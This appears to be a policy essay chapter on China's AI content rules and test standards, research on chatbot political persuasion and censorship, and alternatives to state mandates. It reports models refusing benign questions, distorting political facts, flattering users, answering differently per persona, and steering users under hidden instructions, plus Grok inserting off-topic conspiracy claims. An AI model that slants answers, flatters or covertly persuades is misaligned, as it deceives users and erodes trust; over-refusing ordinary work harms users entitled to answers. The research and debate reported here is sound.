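An Indian court stopped officials from deciding which statements about the government were false. In China, officials decide this and much else about what AI models may say, and a developer must show that its chatbot complies before the public can use it. China therefore offers the best evidence of how a broad content mandate works and how it affects a model's answers.

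### The 2023 measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other agencies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023. The rules cover anyone who uses AI to generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use models without offering them to the public.

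Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve ideals that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism. It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms "the nation's image", undermines national unity, or is "fake and harmful". It also requires providers to take effective measures to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex, age and other characteristics, and to make outputs more accurate and reliable.

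These duties can conflict. Suppose a user asks about Liu Xiaobo, a writer who called for an end to one-party rule, won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, and died in custody in 2017. An accurate answer arguably harms the nation's image, and the Measures do not specify which duty takes priority.

Under Article 17, services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and, before launch, file their algorithms with the regulator. That phrase could cover almost any popular chatbot. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, published by the Central European think tank CEIAS, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed the filing by November 2025.

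The duties continue after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors may demand an explanation of the training data and the rules for labelling it. In serious cases regulators can suspend a service, and they can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

### The government's reasons

In a question-and-answer document about the Measures, the government said that generative AI had brought new opportunities but also false information, privacy violations, data-security problems and discrimination. It cited Xi Jinping's instruction to encourage the technology while guarding against its risks. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023), an article in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, adds fraud to these dangers.

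These concerns are common to most governments, but they do not explain why a correct answer about Liu Xiaobo would be dangerous. Another aim in Article 1 is to preserve national security and the public interest. Judging by the list of prohibited content, the government considers the survival of the socialist system part of both.

Some Chinese researchers argue that AI training tilts toward Western languages and values. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes two Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, whose creators wanted to correct this. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that the models' attitudes varied with the region they came from and the language of the question. This is a good reason for Chinese developers to build models that reflect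 Chinese values, but not a reason to forbid a Chinese company from building a different one. Buyl and colleagues found divisions even among Chinese models, between those made for domestic users and those made for international users.

### Turning values into numbers

Engineers cannot directly test a model for harm to the nation's image. In February 2024, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published a testing method (TC260, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). A national standard with nearly the same numbers took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the 2025 standard.

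A catalogue entry lists the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, as "recommended". However, TC260 told providers to follow its assessment method when they filed with the regulator and to submit the report. The 2025 text also states that it supports filing and testing, so developers have a strong reason to follow it.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight, such as separatism, extremism, and "false and harmful information", come from the political and public-order clause of Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information services.

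The developer then has to show that the model passes a series of tests:

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% show none of the risks |
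| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

Developers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so developers choose which risks the other 7,500 cover. They must update the question banks monthly, and they may not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy".

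Because of the limit on refusals, a Chinese model can't pass by declining every political question. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and health. The developer therefore has to get the model to discuss Chinese politics without producing any of the listed risks, which favors approved answers over refusals. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusals to approved answers in models that interpret images.

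### What the numbers leave open

The standard limits how often a model may harm the nation's image, but it contains no sample questions or approved answers. Developers write their own questions and criteria for judging the answers, including what counts as harm.

On paper, the pass marks are also quite lenient. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still score above 90%. The refusal test is similarly lenient. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on separatism, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, so a model could answer all 12 and still refuse 96% of the sample.

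Developers can't safely rely on the published pass marks alone, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also checks models itself. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. During an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The regulator's unpublished expectations probably matter more to developers than the pass marks.

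The standard tests accuracy much less strictly than political compliance. Developers must use technical measures to make answers fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but an assessor checks only that such measures exist. Gross inaccuracy counts toward the 90% score only as a risk for specialised services. The political duty is therefore much easier to enforce than the duty of accuracy, and a developer worried about a question on Liu Xiaobo knows that a political violation is more likely to cause trouble than an inaccurate answer.

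The numerical test for discrimination includes at least 50 questions on each of the nine kinds. Neither document requires models to show groups of people in fixed proportions, so a developer can comply without a demographic-diversity filter.

The 2025 standard relaxed some earlier controls. TC260 had required companies building on someone else's model to choose one on file with the regulator, and had barred them from training on information that China's internet rules block. The 2025 standard does not repeat either rule. TC260 had also told providers to take measures such as suspending users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set their own limits.

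### Do Chinese models answer differently?

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

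Some of the answers were worse than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key parts of the correct answer, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Not all the Chinese models had this problem, since BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely inaccurate only about 8% of the time.

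Pan and Xu considered explanations other than censorship. If the Chinese models were less capable, or were built for different customers, they should also have done badly on less sensitive questions. On 30 such questions, the gap in refusals was much smaller. ChatGLM, whose tested version predates the Measures, refused least among the Chinese models, but it is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain the difference. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Also, three of the four Chinese models they tested date from 2023.

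*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) isolates political sensitivity better by giving ten models requests that differ only in whether the activity takes place in China or in a foreign or fictional country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They refused requests to mobilise people more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Similarly, earlier research by Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors on Chinese social media allowed much criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead to collective action. Article 17 also singles out services with the capacity for "social mobilization".

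In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as four American models. The underlying rates are less striking than the ratio suggests. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated 5% of the narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, while American models repeated 2% to 3%. The Commerce Department also had an interest in the result, since its secretary used the report to announce that "American AI dominates". But the academic studies found a difference in the same direction.

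Models from other countries withhold political information too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. Models from every region sometimes refused to answer, or left out or played down important facts, mostly in ways tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

Western developers choose to block many of the outputs that Chinese rules prohibit. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), non-Chinese models refused 88.8% of the plain test questions and Chinese models refused 80.3%. When the researchers added an instruction that gave the model a dangerous persona, the Chinese models refused 98%. A high refusal rate on a general safety test therefore reveals little about political censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates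 political censorship from general caution by comparing how often models cooperate with benign claims and with 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Ten of 19 models cooperated with the critical claims almost as often as with the benign ones, or more often, but political censorship explained part of the low cooperation by the two Chinese laboratories' models.

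### Training data, later training or an outer filter?

Models can learn pro-government answers from state media in their training data, even without a mandate on AI. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 3.1 million documents in a widely used open training set with text that overlapped heavily with Chinese state-coordinated media. These documents made up 1.64% of the set's Chinese portion, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material.

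To see whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 further on news articles that the government had scripted. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial American models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese and English answers about equally often.

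The Chinese government thus influences models it does not regulate, by controlling so much of what people publish in Chinese. But that influence can't explain most of the refusals. GPT-3.5 was trained on enough of the same material to answer more favourably in Chinese, yet it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. Pan and Xu also found that a model's country of origin affected refusals far more than the language of the question did.

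**Later training** is a more likely source, because the restrictions persist in openly released weights, which anyone can run without the company's filters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found the gap between requests about China and about other countries even among open-weight models, and CAISI found the same kind of slant in DeepSeek weights that it ran itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Ali Naseh and colleagues, who found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its outputs. A company abroad that builds on such a model may therefore adopt China's content policy without knowing it.

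An open model is also easier to change. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer the censored questions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* also reports that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around. People who download an open model therefore get the state's restrictions with it, but the state can't make those restrictions permanent.

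Some services also have **outer filters**, which sit outside the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through the company's own service but none through an intermediary. The weights were supposedly the same, so something in the company's service probably caused the difference. Pan and Xu also saw restrictions that went beyond single answers, including services that ended and deleted whole conversations.

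The effect of language varies by model. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Language can also change the form of a restriction. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that Chinese models that did not comply with a request were more likely to deflect it, instead of refusing openly, when it was in Chinese. Not all newer models are neutral in English. When Solomon Messing, one of Waight's coauthors, repeated their tests on current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

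### The cost to people who weren't asking about politics

Most questions have nothing to do with Chinese politics, and the models usually answer them normally. In the financial test, eight Chinese models refused in 18 of 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%. Even on Wikipedia material about social issues, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, less than GPT-4.1's 3.9%.

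But the failures are hard to predict. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two of Kimi's refusals concerned Ralph Lauren, an American company whose report mentioned protests in Hong Kong. Six more concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

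A distorted answer is harder for an analyst to notice than a refusal, which at least shows that something is missing. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek gave highly biased accounts of the 2002 SARS outbreak, a vaccine scandal, the early handling of COVID-19 and an HIV epidemic in Henan province. A doctor or public-health student could rely on these accounts without thinking of them as political. Pan and Xu expect people who know little about a subject to be harmed most. Someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo may believe a chatbot that calls him a Japanese scientist, while someone who knows about him may be asking only to test it.

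### What other governments could learn from China

China has shown that a state can enforce a value as vague as "harmony" without defining it. The state needs a list of risks, a passing score, companies that write their own tests, and a regulator that can keep a product off the market. The White House's purchasing rules have fewer of these elements, since OMB's memorandum sets no passing score for neutrality. A democratic government could copy China's limit on how often a model may refuse to answer, and ask for separate results on each topic to avoid the gaps left by China's overall scores.

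It would also have to address the incentive to block too much, which Minnesota's penalties create as well. A Chinese developer that lets a forbidden answer through could lose its right to operate, and the 5% limit on refusals offsets that incentive only for the questions the developer chooses to test.

China's experience is much weaker evidence of how far a mandate would spread in a country with independent courts and a free press. A Chinese developer can't realistically persuade a judge that "the nation's image" is too vague a standard, and Chinese newspapers can't freely report which answers officials have removed. American judges have blocked broad rules on political deepfakes, and India's government dropped its permission rule after protests. Such checks can fail or arrive late, but they give developers and users a chance to narrow a rule.

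China's rules are also designed to protect one political side, whereas a neutrality requirement at least claims to favour none. China had censored its internet for decades before it regulated chatbots, so its developers started with training data that already lacked much of what the government wanted to keep out. A government without that history would have to remove far more from its models to get the same answers.

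## Who should decide what a model says: the state, the developer or the user?

People arguing over content mandates usually assume that a model with slanted answers changes what its users think. If it didn't, governments would have little reason to regulate a model's political slant. Researchers have tested this assumption repeatedly since 2024. They agree that a chatbot can change people's opinions during a conversation about politics, but the effect in ordinary use seems to be much smaller.

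### Experiments on persuasion

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to play a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants then discussed the budget with a version of GPT-3.5 and could revise their allocations. Some versions had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative. Democrats who talked to the conservative model took an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave veterans' services 5.5% more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model took 6.6% away from public safety.

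Only about 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias. Those who did were not noticeably less influenced by it, although the sample was too small to rule out some protection. In a separate task on obscure policies, even the neutral model moved members of both parties toward the liberal position on liberal-backed topics. The researchers measured opinions immediately after a short chat, and their instructions to the models probably produced a cruder slant than most commercial models have.

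Two much larger studies appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. On average, people moved 9.4 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and at least a third of its effect remained a month later.

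The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts and evidence, while tailoring the argument to the user added less than one point. But telling the models to supply facts also made some of them less accurate. In fact-checks, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were rated accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because a Llama model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

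*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Nature*, tested models that argued for a candidate in a national election. More than 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential vote. A commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. By comparison, it estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a model that favoured her.

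Lin and colleagues found that, across countries and models, chatbots made substantially less accurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. A model that meets an equal-treatment requirement by writing equally long and confident arguments for both sides may therefore mislead one side's readers more.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The advantage came largely from how fast the models could supply information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

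Models can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 British adults and found that a conversation with a model raised the share who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so opinion studies may be a poor guide to how AI affects turnout or donations.

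### How much of this happens in ordinary use?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The experiment then ran for another eight weeks.

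The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved a comparison group by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the eight weeks of hidden arguments would have shifted about 1% of votes, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single conversation would have shifted 21%.

Although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage mentions of basic income, the chatbot had few chances to bring it up. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The rest saw only passing remarks, which are much weaker than a sustained argument. Some people still noticed, and on average, users with the altered chatbot rated it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

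Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, so the effect on an issue like abortion would probably be even smaller. However, they added only an instruction and tested only one issue. A developer could retrain its model to be more persuasive or steer it on hundreds of issues for years.

Data on what people ask chatbots also suggest that there are few openings for political influence. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic put the share at 5.75% in late September, using a broader definition that includes public policy and social issues. Claude's users may not be typical, since Epoch AI estimates that only about 4% of American adults used it in a given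 week that April. A survey for the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* suggests that 13% of eligible voters in Britain used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

Suppose 10 million people vote, 13% of them consult a chatbot, and every chatbot has the same slant. If the slant makes 1% of those users switch sides, 13,000 people switch and the winning margin changes by 26,000 votes, or 0.26 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close election. If half of the users had chatbots with the opposite slant, the effects would cancel out.

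A model's slant can also affect people who never ask a chatbot about politics. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a beSpacific post that reprints a paper's abstract, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. Their stated views moved toward the AI's position. Scientific American reports that most participants did not notice the bias and that warning them about it made no difference.

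Neutrality requirements mostly target models' default slant, which few researchers have studied. A Yale team had 1,912 people read about two historical events, according to AI Productivity's *Yale Study*. Those who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries expressed more liberal opinions than those who read Wikipedia, but AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* describes the difference as slight.

A change of opinion doesn't show that a model misled anyone, because good information changes minds too. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In trials with 2,858 people, the UK AI Security Institute found that those who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine, even when the researchers had told the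 chatbot to be persuasive. A legislature that wants to regulate slant should therefore have evidence that the answers are false or selective, not only that readers changed their minds.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for real-world effects matching the laboratory results and found no evidence of them. This is reassuring about large effects, but a slant that influenced many people very slightly would be hard to detect in election results.

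### The case for letting the state set rules

Supporters of mandates have a good argument even if hidden steering has small effects. More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies provide most of the answers. Critics can quote a newspaper article and rivals can correct it, because every reader gets the same one. A chatbot answers each person privately, so users can't see what it told anyone else, and they usually can't see the instructions behind its answers.

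One company's system can also spread a message quickly. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed immediately because the claims were so out of place. They might not have noticed if the claims had appeared only in answers to questions about South Africa.

Competition may not solve the problem, because customers don't always want accuracy. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with varied personalities, cites a finding that flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people do, and that users trust and prefer them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models argued for or against a conspiracy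 theory. People who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards than people who heard the case against it. A company that trains its model on user ratings could therefore make it more popular but less truthful.

Elected legislators are accountable because they debate in public, courts review the laws they pass, and voters can remove them. Voters have no such power over the employees who write a system prompt. Governments already set standards for medicines and food because buyers can't test those products themselves, and a user is in a similar position when a model summarises a law she hasn't read.

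The best reply is that politicians have a personal stake in these answers. Voters ask chatbots about the officials who would write and enforce the rules, and Missouri's attorney general has already threatened to investigate companies over their chatbots' rankings of presidents. Voters can hold a government to account only if they get information that it doesn't control. Accountability is therefore a good argument for regulating medical chatbots and a much weaker one for regulating what models say about politics.

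Velez and colleagues' results also suggest that a company can't easily steer users both subtly and effectively. To persuade more people, its model would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the steering easier to notice. This applies to a deliberate campaign, but users of a model that has always leaned one way on every topic have no earlier version to compare it with.

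### The case against

A mandate to be truthful or neutral requires someone in government to decide what is true or neutral. Even if the first person to decide is fair, the power passes to the next government. The R Street Institute argues that if Colorado may require models to reflect its views on equity, another state or administration may require them to reflect something else. FIRE warns of engineers reshaping their models "to fit every new political climate". If a law required chatbots to follow the health ministry's list of established facts about vaccines, the list might be excellent when the law passed, but a later minister who distrusts vaccines could edit it without asking the legislature.

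Vague rules also encourage refusals and bland, inoffensive answers. Some of this already happens without a mandate. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* describes how developers' guardrails against hateful or prejudiced language can stop models from discussing sensitive subjects, particularly those involving marginalised groups. A student researching a massacre may get no help because descriptions of it resemble abuse.

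A uniform rule can also make every model wrong in the same way. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and a user consults both. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and when only one is wrong, their disagreement can warn her. If a law makes both models give the same official answers, and 10% of those are wrong, the models always agree and she gets no warning.

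Supporters of mandates have a reasonable answer to each of these objections. Every government inherits its predecessors' laws, including those on libel and consumer fraud, and legislatures limit the risk of abuse by writing narrow rules that courts can enforce. A rule against giving the wrong polling date, for example, leaves a future minister little room for abuse. A company's owners or policies can also change, and new management takes control of the model without an election or a court hearing.

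A law can limit refusals directly, as China's testing standard does. Models already seem to lean the same way without any mandate, as American raters found in a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* attributes some of this similarity to models predicting frequent text, which leads them to repeat majority accounts more than minority ones.

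These answers work well for rules about a few checkable facts, but less well for "neutrality" or "misinformation" in general, where a narrow definition would leave out most of what supporters want to regulate. The case against mandates is stronger on contested political questions. The best argument for mandates is that users can't see how developers steer what a model says, but a government can address that without prescribing what the model says.

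### What could replace a mandate

The main alternatives deal with different problems. The table compares how they handle three of them: a developer secretly promotes a policy, a model has picked up a lean from its training data, and a model gives users the answers they want to hear.

| Alternative | Secret promotion of a policy | Accidental lean | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | Give critics a promise to quote | Little help | Help if the rules forbid it and the model complies |
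| Independent audits | Likely to find it if they repeat the same questions | Can measure it against a stated standard | Can find it with test users who hold different views |
| User settings | Little help | Let users ask for other views | May make it worse |
| Competing models | Users may leave if they notice | Help if rivals lean differently | May make it worse |
| A publicly funded model | Offers a comparison | Offers a comparison | Depends on its design |

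OpenAI already publishes rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same in Claude's constitution. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. The change may well produce better answers, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a model has violated a broad value than a specific instruction.

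Published rules are still useful. If a company promises that its model won't volunteer political opinions, journalists can test the model and a consumer regulator can compare the promise with the company's conduct. But the company can rewrite its rules at any time, and the model can be biased in ways the rules don't mention. A law requiring developers to publish their rules and keep dated copies would at least create a record of each change. If the law also prescribed the wording, it would raise the constitutional problems of compelled disclosure.

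Auditors examine a model's answers directly. Velez and colleagues argue that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could detect a sudden change by repeatedly asking the same questions. They think broader steering would be easier to find because it would affect more answers. Auditors would need to disguise themselves, because models answer differently when they infer who is asking. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which AI-controlled users with different political personas converse with ChatGPT and Grok to test whether either system presents different facts to different personas.

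Even auditors who pose as ordinary users see only the answers to their own questions. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which outside researchers write questions about real conversations, and Claude answers them after reading a sample of those conversations. The partners include METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The pilot could show what users receive, but Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, and its own model reads the conversations. A law could give qualified researchers access without the company's approval.

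An audit also needs a standard, and an official standard of neutrality would bring back the problems of a mandate. The state could avoid this by requiring developers to give auditors access and letting several auditors publish results under their own standards. Readers might then see that a model passes a test of even-handedness but fails one based on public opinion. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by asking three outside groups to help review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations (Anthropic, on its election safeguards).

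User settings work well for questions of value. One person who asks about the death penalty may want both sides, while another wants the best case for abolition, and neither preference harms anyone else. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* suggests that a choice of chatbot personas might give people more control over how they form their beliefs, but notes that researchers have hardly studied this. People who never change their settings get the developer's default, so that default still matters most.

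User settings should not change the facts a model reports. A user who picks a conservative or progressive persona should still get the correct unemployment rate. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. A developer could therefore offer different outlooks and apply the same accuracy instruction to all.

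Competition goes further by letting companies build models with different outlooks. The R Street Institute expects users to leave models whose bias they dislike. An openly partisan model may also have less influence over people who disagree with it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people were harder to persuade when they believed the model was politically biased. This seems to conflict with the autocomplete experiments, in which warnings failed. People may resist an opponent's argument more easily than a suggestion that finishes their own sentence.

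But if conservatives and progressives each choose a model that agrees with them, the slants may cancel out in an election while each user hears only one side. Many people also use whatever model comes with their phone or their employer's software. Competition also allows propagandists to offer models. In the *Science* study, training a small open model to choose persuasive replies made it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A mandate on large developers would not apply to someone running such a model on a laptop.

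A government could instead fund its own model, with published training data and an independent board like those of some public broadcasters. This would give users another source to compare and leave private developers free to disagree. It would not help people who didn't use it, and ministers would be tempted to interfere with its answers. Public money might achieve more if spent on measurement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run several of the largest persuasion experiments without deciding what any commercial chatbot should say.
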